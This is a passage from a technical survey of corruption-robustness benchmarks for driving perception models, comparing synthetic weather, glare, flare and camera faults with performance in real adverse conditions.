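| YOLOv3 | 33.74 | 0.19 | 48.07 |

Both detectors fail almost completely in their worst case, but this doesn't show that rain alone can cause such a failure, because an image at a quarter of its normal brightness is hard to read even without rain. The highest scores probably don't reflect performance on clean images, because the number of drops doesn't depend on the rainfall.

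Their method leaves the road looking dry. Real rain darkens asphalt and makes it reflective, so a car's upside-down reflection may appear in pixels that the annotators labelled as road. To simulate this, a program would need the shape and shininess of the road surface. The 2020 rain-rendering study also tried image-to-image translation, in which a network learns from examples to convert one kind of picture into another. Such a network could in principle learn to reproduce wet surfaces from photographs of rainy streets, but it may also move edges away from the original labels. None of the losses above isolates the effect of a wet road.

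### Snow and the 3D Common Corruptions

Rendered snow works much like rendered rain. The program places flakes between the camera and the scene, draws closer ones larger, and leaves out any that an object hides. A flake one metre from the lens looks ten times as wide as the same flake at ten metres. Snow on the ground also causes problems for a car because it covers lane markings and kerbs, but adding flakes to a summer photograph leaves the road bare.

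In 2022, Kar and colleagues brought depth into a general set of degradations, the *3D Common Corruptions* that DetecBench uses alongside the common 15. Their fog thickens with distance, and their motion blur depends on distance too. If a camera with a focal length of $f$ pixels moves sideways by $b$ metres during the exposure, an object at depth $Z$ smears across

$$s = \frac{f\,b}{Z}$$

pixels. With $f = 1000$ and a movement of 2 centimetres, a cyclist two metres away smears across 10 pixels and a lorry 20 metres away across only one. The motion blur in ImageNet-C would smear both equally. That is right for a camera that turns on the spot, but not for one that a moving car carries past the scene.

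COCO photographs have no stereo partner, so a network has to estimate their depth from a single picture. These estimates usually rank points from near to far without giving distances in metres, so researchers can't set the fog to a specific visibility, such as the 150 metres used in Foggy Cityscapes. The near-total failure of detectors under 3D fog and motion blur in DetecBench may partly reflect corruptions that are unrealistically strong, even though their mechanism is realistic. Even in Foggy Cityscapes, only 30% of the light from an object 20 metres away reaches the camera at $\beta = 0.06$.

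### Reflections, glare and lens flare

A pane of glass adds a second scene to the one behind it. If $T$ is the scene that the camera is pointed at and $R$ the reflected one, a simple model of the picture is

$$I = \mathrm{clip}\left(a\,T + b\,(k * R),\; 0,\; 1\right),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of light that the glass lets through and reflects, and $k$ is a blur kernel, since the reflected objects are usually out of focus.

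Each surface of a pane reflects about 4% of the light that hits it straight on, so $b$ is around 0.08. The reflection can still be strong because $R$ can be much brighter than $T$. If a sunlit dashboard is twelve times as bright as the shaded street ahead, its reflection is about as bright as the street. A slanted windscreen can reflect a larger share of the light.

Xia and colleagues made the ReflectCityscapes test set by mixing PASCAL VOC photographs into Cityscapes frames, using two existing methods for simulating reflections. The labels describe only the street, so a model loses points if it marks a reflected person or bus as real, which is appropriate for a driving benchmark. The choice of reflected images is less convincing, because a windscreen mostly reflects the dashboard, while PASCAL VOC photographs show objects such as sofas and aeroplanes.

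The set was meant for restoring images as well as segmenting them. For segmentation under reflections, Xia and colleagues show example pictures but report no mIoU. For reflection removal, they report the *peak signal-to-noise ratio*, a measure of how close the restored image is to the original. Their method reaches 32.06 decibels, compared with 30.80 for the best competitor. Another competitor has the same two scores as a rain-removal method elsewhere in the paper, probably because of a copying error. Running the detectors and segmentation networks from the earlier benchmarks on these images would make the set a proper corruption test.

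Glare needs no second scene, only a strong light. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, add a round glow at a random position:

$$I' = \mathrm{clip}\left(I + 255\,a\, e^{-d^2/(2r^2)},\; 0,\; 255\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance from the centre of the glow in pixels, $r$ is between 150 and 300, and the intensity $a$ is between 1.0 and 1.5. At the strongest setting, even a black pixel becomes pure white if it lies within 270 pixels of the centre.

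The tests cover visual question-answering models, not detectors. The table shows the percentage of questions about a set of street scenes that the models answered correctly. Most of the questions concern objects, numbers and directions.

| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 41.5 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 34.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
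| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 44.2 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 36.3 |

Glare lowers the first three models' scores more than any other corruption does. Clipping is a likely reason, since saturated areas lose all detail, while fog weakens contrast but leaves edges in place. DriveFusionQA scores slightly higher under every corruption than on clean images, which suggests that its answers depend little on the picture. On a second set, with questions from French driving theory tests, glare changed every model's score by one point or less. Those questions also draw on knowledge of driving, so a model may be able to answer some of them with little information from the image.

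Lens flare also starts with a strong light, but the lens determines its shape. *Improving Lens Flare Removal with General-Purpose Pipeline and Multiple Light Sources Recovery* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *scattering flare*, caused by dust or wear on the front of the lens, from *reflective flare*, caused by light reflecting inside it. Flares can appear as halos, streaks or bright blobs.

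Earlier work on flare removal simply added a flare image $F$ to a scene $S$. Zhou and colleagues object that cameras don't behave like this. With a strong light in view, automatic exposure shortens the shutter time and the rest of the picture gets darker. They took 100 photographs with an iPhone 13 Pro to check, and the average exposure was 13 times shorter when there was a strong light. They therefore use a weighted average,

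$$I = (1 - W)\,S + W F + N,$$

in which $N$ is a little noise and the weight $W$ rises with the brightness of the flare at each pixel. (The formula they print for $W$ falls with brightness, but their explanation makes clear that the sign is a slip.)

For example, a scene pixel has a brightness of 0.5, and the weight $W$ rises moderately steeply with flare brightness. Where the flare is 0.9, $W$ is 0.88 and the result is 0.85, while simple addition would give 1.4 and clip the pixel to white. Where the flare is only 0.1, $W$ is 0.12 and the pixel darkens to 0.45, while simple addition would brighten it to 0.6. The glare formula from 2026 uses simple addition, so it leaves the rest of the street as bright as before and probably understates the damage far from the light.

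A detector could plausibly mistake a flare for an object, since a small, round, coloured blob against a dark sky looks a lot like a traffic light, and two side by side resemble headlights. Zhou and colleagues mention object detection in self-driving cars as a task that flare degrades, but their data are for cleaning up images, so the confusion with traffic lights is an inference. To test it, researchers could blend flares from Flare7K, a collection of 5,000 scattering and 2,000 reflective night-time flare images, into labelled street scenes and count the new boxes that a detector draws on the flares.

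### Damage that spreads to clean parts of the image

Glare, flare and drops on the glass all affect only part of a picture. Whether the rest stays safe depends on the network, because segmentation models combine information from large areas. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, a study in a 2026 journal volume, measured this for 14 segmentation models on the Cityscapes validation images. They apply a corruption $c$ through a mask $M$, which is 1 where the image is damaged and 0 elsewhere:

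$$x_M = c(x)\,M + x\,(1 - M).$$

The program divides each image into squares of 256 × 256 pixels and corrupts each square with probability one half. It then computes accuracy separately for the corrupted and clean squares. The table gives the results at the strongest of three severities.

| Model | Clean image | Noise: damaged squares | Noise: clean squares | Snow: damaged squares | Snow: clean squares |
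|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9 | 42.2 | 77.7 | 21.1 | 74.5 |
| BiSeNet, ResNet-101 | 82.3 | 22.4 | 70.7 | 19.8 | 68.2 |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet | 80.6 | 16.3 | 58.1 | 22.3 | 66.1 |
| DeepLabV3, MobileNet | 76.7 | 20.2 | 57.6 | 25.2 | 59.9 |
| PSPNet | 81.6 | 15.6 | 59.8 | 11.6 | 60.4 |
| PIDNet-S | 80.0 | 12.2 | 52.8 | 18.2 | 61.2 |

PIDNet-S, a convolutional network for real-time use, loses 27 points in clean squares, while the transformer SegFormer-B1 loses 3. The snow results show most clearly that recognizing things in corrupted squares and limiting the effect on clean squares are separate abilities. SegFormer-B1 recognizes less in the snowy squares than DeepLabV3 with a MobileNet backbone, but loses only 6 points in the clean squares, compared with 17 for DeepLabV3.

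Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues credit global attention, which lets a transformer draw on undamaged areas anywhere in the image. But when they put a 100 × 100 pixel adversarial patch in the centre of an image, a transformer's accuracy elsewhere in it fell from 73% to 25%, and to 17% with a stronger attack. DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone withstood such patches much better. Global attention apparently helps when the damaged area contains meaningless noise, but hurts when an attacker has designed it to mislead the model.

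The large losses in clean squares call for some caution because the test pattern resembles an irregular chessboard. Every clean pixel is within 128 pixels of the edge of its square, and the area beyond that edge is often damaged. A lens also wouldn't produce the straight borders between squares. A single flare in one corner would leave most of the image much further from any damage, so its effect elsewhere should be weaker. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues also varied how much of the image was damaged. The DeepLab models did about as well as SegFormer when snow covered little of the image, but fell behind as it spread. Under Gaussian noise, SegFormer was clearly ahead even when the damaged areas were small.

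## Camera faults and what a severity level measures

Camera faults such as dead pixels, a wrong colour setting or a loose cable can corrupt images, as rain and glare can. In 2024, Liu, Wang and colleagues published a benchmark of such faults in the *International Journal of Computer Vision*. They applied sixteen faults at five severity levels to COCO and to BDD100K, the American driving footage that Altındiş and colleagues also used, and tested twelve detectors, including two-stage, one-stage and transformer models.

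### Sixteen ways for a camera to fail

A typical camera sensor records only one colour per pixel because a mosaic of red, green and blue filters covers it. An *image signal processor* turns this raw recording into an ordinary picture. It subtracts the faint signal the sensor produces even in darkness, brightens the corners the lens leaves dim, replaces faulty pixels, fills in the two missing colours at each pixel, and adjusts colour and brightness. The picture then travels through memory and a cable to the computer that runs the detector.

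Liu and colleagues' project page, *real word corruptions*, groups the faults by where they arise. The last column below describes what each fault usually does to a picture.

| Part | Fault | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Fog | pale, low-contrast picture |
| | Lens obstruction | something covers part of the view |
| | Focus motor damage | blur |
| | CCD sensor damage | noise |
| | CMOS sensor damage | noise |
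| Image processor | Too little black-level correction | black turns grey |
| | Too much black-level correction | shadows turn black |
| | Lens shading correction | uneven brightness from centre to corners |
| | White balance | colour cast |
| | Bad-pixel correction | isolated wrong dots |
| | Colour filter interpolation | false colours at fine edges |
| | Gamma correction | mid-tones too dark or too bright |
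| | Colour space conversion | wrong colours everywhere |
| Circuit board | Synchronization | frames or rows arrive at the wrong time |
| | Memory | damaged blocks of the picture |
| | Transfer harness | data lost in the cable |

COCO contains no raw sensor data, so programs have to simulate all these faults on finished photographs. This reverses the order for sensor damage, which in a real camera occurs before the image is processed. The order matters because processing changes the size of an error. Gamma correction, for instance, stretches dark tones. With the common exponent of 1/2.2, a sensor error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 changes a dark pixel (0.01) by about 12 brightness steps out of 255, but a bright one (0.8) by only about one.

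*RAW-Adapter* (2025) introduces RAW-Bench, a benchmark that correctly degrades the raw data before processing it. RAW-Bench covers lighting, weather, blur and sensor damage, for object detection on a raw version of PASCAL and for semantic segmentation on iPhone images. It deliberately leaves out processor faults such as a wrong white balance, which make up half of Liu and colleagues' list.

Testing twelve detectors on two datasets, with sixteen faults at five levels each, gives 1,920 scores. According to *systematic evaluation results*, another page of the project site, the main table averages each detector's error over the five levels and then over the two datasets. A fault that greatly increases error on driving footage but barely affects it on COCO therefore gets a moderate average.

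Liu and colleagues found that colour-changing faults were especially harmful, and that a high score on clean images did not guarantee robustness. Existing methods for improving robustness helped only to a limited extent. Transformer detectors missed fewer objects than the other two kinds. The team recommends one-stage detectors for systems that must work in several settings, but Altındiş and colleagues found that multi-stage models transferred better to street scenes.

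An earlier study, *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), also simulated faults in the lens, the colour filter, the sensor and the processor. In its analysis of lens failures, the AP of FastBox fell from 87% to 60% and that of SqueezeDet+ from 89% to 57%. Detectors that combine two cameras to judge distance performed badly when only one camera failed. None of the detectors were trained with colour augmentation, which could partly explain why colour faults do so much harm.

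### Sorting faults by cause and by appearance

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) presents COCO-Degradation, a benchmark that includes both camera faults and older corruptions. It has 59 *operators*, functions that degrade an image. Nineteen are the ImageNet-C corruptions, including the four for validation. Another 24 come from research on image quality, in which people rate how bad a degraded picture looks. The other 16 are camera and system faults modelled on Liu and colleagues' list. The benchmark applies every operator at five severity levels to all 5,000 COCO validation images, which produces almost 1.5 million degraded images.

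Liu and colleagues' repository did not state a software licence, so the team wrote its own code for the camera faults. Results for a fault of the same name may therefore differ between the two benchmarks. The team's measurements include a "broken sensor" in place of the synchronization fault.

Each operator has two tags. The *cause* tag gives the stage at which the fault arises: the environment, the sensor and optics, the image processing, or the data transfer. The *effect* tag gives one of eleven visible effects, such as noise, blur, occlusion or compression. For example, a dead pixel on the sensor and a failure of bad-pixel correction both look like noise, but the first requires a new sensor and the second a software update.

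Four causes and eleven effects allow 44 combinations, but Becker and colleagues reduce these to twelve groups. Ten groups pair one effect with one main cause, one collects transfer faults whatever they look like, and one collects faults that appear only in video, such as flicker. This makes the groups almost a list of effects. Becker and colleagues' main example is that defocus, motion blur and smoothing by the image processor look alike but behave differently, yet there is only one blur group, with the sensor and optics as its main cause. A researcher who wants to compare causes has to use the tags of the individual operators.

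### Three measures of image change

The more useful part of the work is a measurement of how much each operator changes an image at each level. *Peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) expresses the root mean square error in decibels. For values between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{RMSE}},$$

so an error of 0.1 gives 20 dB, and each further drop of 6 dB doubles the error. A lower value means a more damaged image. SSIM is the patch-by-patch comparison that Michaelis and colleagues tried in 2019. *LPIPS* (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images into a trained network and compares the features they produce. It is zero for identical images and rises with the difference.

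The table gives the average PSNR in decibels for some of the operators.

| Operator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Defocus blur | 24.6 | 23.6 | 22.2 | 21.4 | 20.7 |
| Glass blur | 23.5 | 23.7 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| Frost | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Elastic transformation | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
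| JPEG | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| White balance fault | 29.9 | 29.6 | 28.9 | 28.1 | 27.3 |
| Gamma fault | 14.5 | 29.8 | 16.6 | 13.2 | 11.5 |
| Colour space fault | 19.7 | 14.0 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| Broken sensor | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

The noise figures agree with the settings in the code. Without clipping, a standard deviation of 0.08 would give 21.9 dB and one of 0.38 would give 8.4 dB. The measured values are slightly higher because clipping limits extreme values.

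By this measure, the strongest JPEG compression changes an image less than the weakest Gaussian noise does. Elastic transformation is milder at level 3 than at level 2, and milder at level 5 than at level 1, because only the two lowest levels shift whole parts of the image a long way. The gamma fault almost disappears at level 2, presumably because its exponent is close to the correct value there. The broken-sensor fault looks equally severe at every level.

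Operators with the same name can also differ. COCO-Degradation includes two versions of Gaussian blur, one from ImageNet-C and one from image-quality research.

| Gaussian blur | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, PSNR | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Image quality, PSNR | 50.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| ImageNet-C, LPIPS | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Image quality, LPIPS | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

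By both PSNR and LPIPS, level 3 of the image-quality version is about as strong as level 1 of the ImageNet-C version, and level 4 of the first is about as strong as level 2 of the second. At level 5 the two blurs are nearly equal on these measures, but their distance from a perfect SSIM is 0.03 in one table and 0.39 in the other. The team probably computed SSIM with different settings for the two families, so the SSIM columns should not be compared.

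Liu and colleagues found that colour faults are harmful. The ImageNet-C results seem to contradict this, because saturation, the only corruption in that set that mainly changes colour, lowered Mask R-CNN's score by just two points at severity 3. But saturation's LPIPS at that level is only 0.08, compared with 0.63 for the colour space fault. The white balance fault also changes colour, and its LPIPS is 0.08 too. If Liu and colleagues' own versions have similar strengths, their finding may mostly reflect that some colour faults were set very high.

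### Detector losses and two suspicious results

Becker and colleagues ran a medium-sized YOLOv10 on all these images, and used YOLOv9, YOLO11 and RT-DETR as a check. They report that the ImageNet-C corruptions generally reduce AP more than the image-quality operators do at the same level. They attribute this to ImageNet-C being meant to stress models, while image-quality researchers choose steps that people can tell apart. Unlike both, camera and system faults sometimes make AP collapse suddenly instead of declining steadily.

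The image-quality operators may also have a weaker effect on AP because some of them barely change the image. Five of the 24, including impulse noise and quantization, have a PSNR of 50 dB at every level, the value that marks a practically unchanged image. The PSNR of this family's JPEG operator, by contrast, falls from 4.9 to 0.5 dB. A PSNR of 0.5 dB corresponds to an average error of 0.94, as if nearly every black pixel had turned white and every white pixel black. JPEG compression does not do that at any quality setting, so the operator or the measurement very likely contains an error. The comparison between the two families needs repeating once someone has checked these functions. The ImageNet-C figures show no signs of similar errors.

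### What uneven levels do to an average

The mPC of Michaelis and colleagues weights all five severity levels equally. For Gaussian noise, the levels span almost 12 dB, from a grainy but readable picture to one in which a detector finds hardly anything. For JPEG compression, they span less than 4 dB, so the five scores are closer to one test repeated with small variations.

The spacing of severity levels can greatly change a network's average score. In Lehman and colleagues' segmentation tests with Gaussian noise, DeepLabv3+ fell from 55.5 at level 1 to 3.5 at level 5 and averaged 27.7 over the five levels. If the noise levels had started at the same point but covered a range as narrow as that of JPEG, from 22.3 to 18.6 dB in equal steps, the average would have been about 48, based on interpolation between the measured scores. This figure is rough because the PSNR values are for COCO and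 the segmentation scores are for PASCAL VOC. The same network that looks highly vulnerable to noise on the original scale would look fairly robust on the narrower one.

Comparisons between models are safer, since all of them are tested at the same severity levels. But if one detector is better in light noise and another in heavy noise, the spacing of the levels determines which has the higher average.

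Testing at a single severity level avoids averaging across levels, but the result can still mislead. SemSegBench and DetecBench use severity 3, which for elastic transformation is the mildest of the five levels on all three measures, while severity 2 is the strongest. A curve of average AP against severity can also mislead, because elastic transformation gets easier from severity 2 to 3 while the other corruptions get harder.

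### Boxes that stay behind

Becker and colleagues point out a second fault in elastic transformation. It moves objects but leaves their labelled boxes in place, so a detector that draws a perfect box around a displaced object loses points.

The loss depends on the size of the object. A sideways shift of 20 pixels leaves a pedestrian 100 pixels wide with an IoU of 0.67, as in the opening example, and the box passes four of COCO's ten thresholds. For a distant pedestrian of 30 by 60 pixels, the same shift reduces the IoU to 0.20. The box fails at every threshold, so the benchmark records both a false detection and a missed person. If the shift is only 4 pixels, as it might be at the higher levels, the small pedestrian's IoU is 0.76 and the box passes six thresholds.

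Some of the measured loss therefore comes from misaligned labels rather than failed recognition. This has little effect on the overall score, because elastic transformation contributes only 5 of the 75 scores averaged in mPC. Even if misaligned labels lowered the score by 15 points at every severity level, mPC would fall by one point. For claims about elastic transformation itself, or about geometric distortion in general, this error could account for most of the measured loss.

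PSNR has the same weakness because it compares each pixel with the original pixel at the same position. A sharp photograph shifted by 20 pixels gets a poor PSNR, although a person would see nothing wrong with it. The 12.8 dB at level 2 is therefore lower than the visible damage warrants.

The remedy is to move the labels too, as Kamann and Rother did for barrel distortion. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, marks which of its 23 corruptions require new positions for the labelled heads. Detection boxes are slightly harder to move than points because a warped box may no longer be a rectangle. With COCO, a program could warp the object outlines and draw a new box around each.

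### Image distance and difficulty

Becker and colleagues treat their measurements as a description of how much an image has changed, not as a prediction of how hard it is for a detector. They advise against using them to set severity levels with equal PSNR. The weak correlations that Michaelis and colleagues found in 2019 had already suggested the same distinction.

As a further check, the table compares the measured strengths of eleven corruptions with Altındiş and colleagues' scores for Mask R-CNN, also on COCO and at severity 3. The model's mask AP on clean images is 37.1.

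| Corruption, severity 3 | Mask AP | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 35.2 | 22.9 | 0.08 |
| Fog | 28.8 | 12.3 | 0.31 |
| Spatter | 25.1 | 22.5 | 0.26 |
| Contrast | 24.1 | 14.4 | 0.34 |
| Frost | 18.8 | 9.7 | 0.39 |
| JPEG | 17.8 | 26.7 | 0.29 |
| Gaussian blur | 17.2 | 22.9 | 0.40 |
| Gaussian noise | 16.1 | 15.8 | 0.51 |
| Defocus blur | 15.5 | 22.2 | 0.43 |
| Impulse noise | 14.2 | 15.2 | 0.49 |
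| Motion blur | 13.5 | 20.2 | 0.36 |

PSNR does not predict mask AP here, as the correlation between them is −0.01. Setting severity levels by equal PSNR would make fog much milder than it is now and JPEG compression much stronger, even though JPEG already lowers mask AP by more than twice as many points as fog.

LPIPS does much better, with a correlation of −0.84. This is plausible because LPIPS compares the features of a trained network, and a detector also works on features. Without saturation, the correlation weakens to −0.66. JPEG remains an exception, with a slightly lower LPIPS than fog. Eleven corruptions and one model are not enough to build a new scale on, but Becker and colleagues' caution seems more justified for PSNR than for LPIPS.

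Another option is to measure difficulty directly, by the loss that each level causes in a set of models. *CrowdCC* reports this loss for its three levels. Average performance gets worse from one level to the next for all 23 corruptions, but at very different rates. For far-field defocus, the relative loss rises from 18% to 182%. A scale built on such losses would have equal steps for the models used to define it, but not necessarily for later models.

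Becker and colleagues keep the original levels and publish the measured strengths alongside them. Their library, imdeg, can also match levels by measured strength, using the closest of the five original settings. The matching often fails at the top of the scale because no stronger setting exists.

Keeping the old scale is sensible despite its faults, because the Tübingen results from 2019 and the thousands of evaluations in SemSegBench and DetecBench all use it. With new levels, researchers would have to run the Faster R-CNN of 2019 again to tell whether a detector from 2026 resists noise better. The uneven spacing also does less harm when researchers publish the score for every corruption and level instead of only the average, since readers can then leave out elastic transformation or compare two corruptions at similar strengths.

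## Whether synthetic corruption predicts performance in real bad weather

Uneven severity levels would matter less if the scores predicted how well a model performs in real bad weather. Michaelis and colleagues claimed in 2019 that they do, based on three tests with Faster R-CNN. Two tests used BDD100K, which labels each photograph with its weather and time of day, and the third used Foggy Cityscapes.

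### Faster R-CNN in rain, snow and darkness

For the weather test, they trained the detector only on BDD100K images labelled "clear" and tested it on 725 clear, 725 rainy and 725 snowy images. They kept the test sets equal in size because AP tends to fall as a set grows. They also trained the detector on daytime images and compared its scores on daytime and nighttime images. They then repeated these tests after adding a stylized copy of every training image, a method that had raised scores on the corrupted datasets.

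| Test images | Normal training | Share kept | With stylized copies | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, clear | 27.8 | | 27.7 | |
| BDD100K, rain | 27.6 | 99.3% | 28.0 | 101.1% |
| BDD100K, snow | 23.6 | 84.9% | 24.2 | 87.4% |
| BDD100K, day | 30.0 | | 30.0 | |
| BDD100K, night | 21.5 | 71.7% | 22.5 | 75.0% |
| Cityscapes, clear | 36.4 | | 36.3 | |
| Foggy Cityscapes, visibility 600 m | 30.2 | 83.0% | 32.2 | 88.7% |
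| Foggy Cityscapes, visibility 300 m | 25.1 | 69.0% | 29.9 | 82.4% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, visibility 150 m | 18.7 | 51.4% | 26.2 | 72.2% |

Rain appears harmless, but Michaelis and colleagues warn that images labelled "rainy" often show only a wet road. They also seem to have sorted the images by weather alone. If the clear set contains more night scenes than the rainy one, the comparison would understate how much rain hurts performance.

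The largest loss and the largest gains are on Foggy Cityscapes, which is synthetic. Michaelis and colleagues include it among their "natural distortions" because they consider it highly realistic. They could not test real fog because the BDD100K validation set has only 13 foggy images.

Training with stylized copies also helps on real photographs, though less than on synthetic corruptions. It adds only 0.4 points in rain, 0.6 in snow and 1.0 at night. The gains look larger as a share of the points that the normally trained detector loses, at 14% for real snow and 12% for real darkness. The share is 21% on corrupted Cityscapes images and 42% for the densest synthetic fog.

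Robustness to synthetic corruption doesn't always carry over to real conditions. A detector trained only on stylized images kept a larger share of its clean score than the normal detector on all three corrupted datasets, but a slightly smaller share at night, 70.0% compared with 71.7%. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that synthetic and natural robustness are connected. Their evidence comes from one detector trained in three ways, so it can't show whether a ranking of different models would carry over.

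### Photographs of real weather in ACDC

To rank segmentation models in real weather, researchers need many photographs with pixel labels. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) provide 4,006 in *ACDC*: 1,000 each in fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 at night. They drove around Switzerland with a GoPro camera and kept only footage in which the condition was intense. Each recording has only one condition, so the foggy images have no rain and were all taken in daytime. The labels use the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, so a network trained on one dataset can be tested on the other without changes.

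Labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average. Annotators first labelled what they could recognize in the bad-weather photograph, then filled in unclear areas using the video and a second photograph taken at roughly the same place in clear daylight. A model can therefore lose points for missing things that are almost invisible, just as it can under strong synthetic fog.

Networks trained on Cityscapes perform much worse on ACDC, where DeepLabv3+ scores only 41.6 across all four conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues argue that the visual conditions cause this drop, not the location, since both datasets show central Europe. But the datasets use different cameras, and ACDC also includes motorways and rural roads. Another experiment, in which they trained DeepLabv3+ on one ACDC condition at a time and tested it on all four, suggests that such differences matter.

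| Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC, fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC, night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| ACDC, rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC, snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

The network trained on ACDC's night images scores 12.8 points higher in fog than the one trained on Cityscapes. It was trained on only 400 images, none of which showed fog, while the Cityscapes network was trained on 2,975. Training on dark, low-contrast scenes may have helped, but so may training on images from ACDC's camera and streets. A Cityscapes network's drop in score on ACDC therefore doesn't measure the effect of weather alone.

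### Do the rankings agree?

In May 2025, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues published *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, the most direct test so far. They took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and scored each on ACDC and on Cityscapes images with the 15 common corruptions at severity 3. The models cover 26 combinations of architecture and backbone, from UNet (2015) to Mask2Former, SegFormer and InternImage. The team then correlated the two sets of mIoU scores.

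The last two columns of the table restate the published correlations in more familiar terms. The share of variation is the square of the correlation $r$. The final column estimates how often two randomly chosen models would rank in the same order on the synthetic and real scores. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$, and guessing would give 50%.

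| Synthetic corruption | ACDC condition | Correlation | Variation accounted for | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | all four | 0.759 | 58% | 77% |
| Snow | snow | 0.867 | 75% | 83% |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 | 46% | 74% |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 | 12% | 61% |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 | 7% | 59% |

The mean over all corruptions is a useful guide to how models rank on ACDC, though it would put nearly one pair of models in four in the wrong order. The Generalization Ability Measure, a model's worst score over the 15 corruptions, does slightly better. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for relative comparisons, and even that researchers don't need to photograph real adverse conditions. Their results for fog and night are hard to reconcile with the second claim, and they acknowledge that the proxy fails for some corruptions.

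The result for night is unsurprising because the brightness corruption makes images lighter, so the comparison tests whether a model that handles overexposure also handles darkness. None of the 15 corruptions imitates rain, which is included only in the ACDC average, and the study reports no separate correlation for it.

The results for fog are harder to explain because frost, a flat overlay of ice crystals, predicts scores in real fog better than synthetic fog does. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog may affect models in moderately similar ways. But frost may also be a harsher test that separates robust models from fragile ones more clearly in general. The same could be true of snow, so its high correlation doesn't prove that synthetic snow resembles real snow. A table comparing every corruption with every ACDC condition would help test this. If synthetic snow predicted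 scores in real rain and fog as well as it does in real snow, resemblance would be a poor explanation.

The individual figures are also uncertain. If the 26 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.53 to 0.89 for the mean and from about −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. But six are SegFormers and five are InternImages, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. ACDC's test labels are not public, and if the team used the validation set, each condition had only about 100 images.

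Even if synthetic and real scores were perfectly correlated, the synthetic scores could be far from the real ones. Suppose three models score 60, 50 and 40 under synthetic snow and 30, 25 and 20 in real snow. The correlation is 1, but the synthetic scores are twice the real ones. Such a benchmark can help a developer choose between two networks, but finding out whether a car will recognize enough of the road in a snowstorm still requires testing on photographs of real snowstorms.

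### Clean accuracy as a common cause

A network that segments streets better in clear weather will probably also segment them better in real snow and under synthetic noise. Scores in snow and under noise could therefore correlate even if resistance to noise were unrelated to resistance to snow.

The usual way to check is a *partial correlation*, which measures how far two quantities still agree after removing what a third one predicts. If $S$ is the synthetic score, $W$ the score in real weather and $C$ the clean score, it is

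$$r_{SW \cdot C} = \frac{r_{SW} - r_{SC}\, r_{WC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{SC}^2)(1 - r_{WC}^2)}}.$$

With $r_{SW}$ at the published 0.759, the partial correlation depends heavily on the other two correlations. If clean scores correlate at 0.6 with both synthetic-corruption scores and real-weather scores, the partial correlation is 0.62, so the benchmark adds a lot of information. At 0.8 it is only 0.33. At 0.87 it is practically zero, and a researcher could rank the models by clean accuracy alone.

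Agnihotri and colleagues don't control for clean accuracy. They could do so without retesting any models, since *SemSegBench & DetecBench* includes the full set of evaluations. They should also check the correlation within model families. If old ResNets do badly on both tests and modern backbones do well on both, the overall correlation can be high even when a different modern backbone does best on each test.

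Clean accuracy does not seem to be the whole explanation. On Cityscapes, HRNet scores 80.4 and the older DeepLabv2 only 65.1, though on different parts of the dataset. On ACDC, DeepLabv2 leads by 38.0 to 35.3 overall and by 30.1 to 20.6 at night. Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that HRNet had overfitted to Cityscapes. When they trained it on both datasets together, it scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so the design can handle bad weather.

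The weak correlation (0.270) between brightness and night scores also suggests that clean accuracy does not largely determine performance at night. Brightness is one of the mildest corruptions for most models, so scores under it should be fairly close to clean scores. They should therefore correlate more strongly with night scores if clean accuracy mattered that much. This evidence is indirect and applies only to night.

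### COCO-O and the case for natural images

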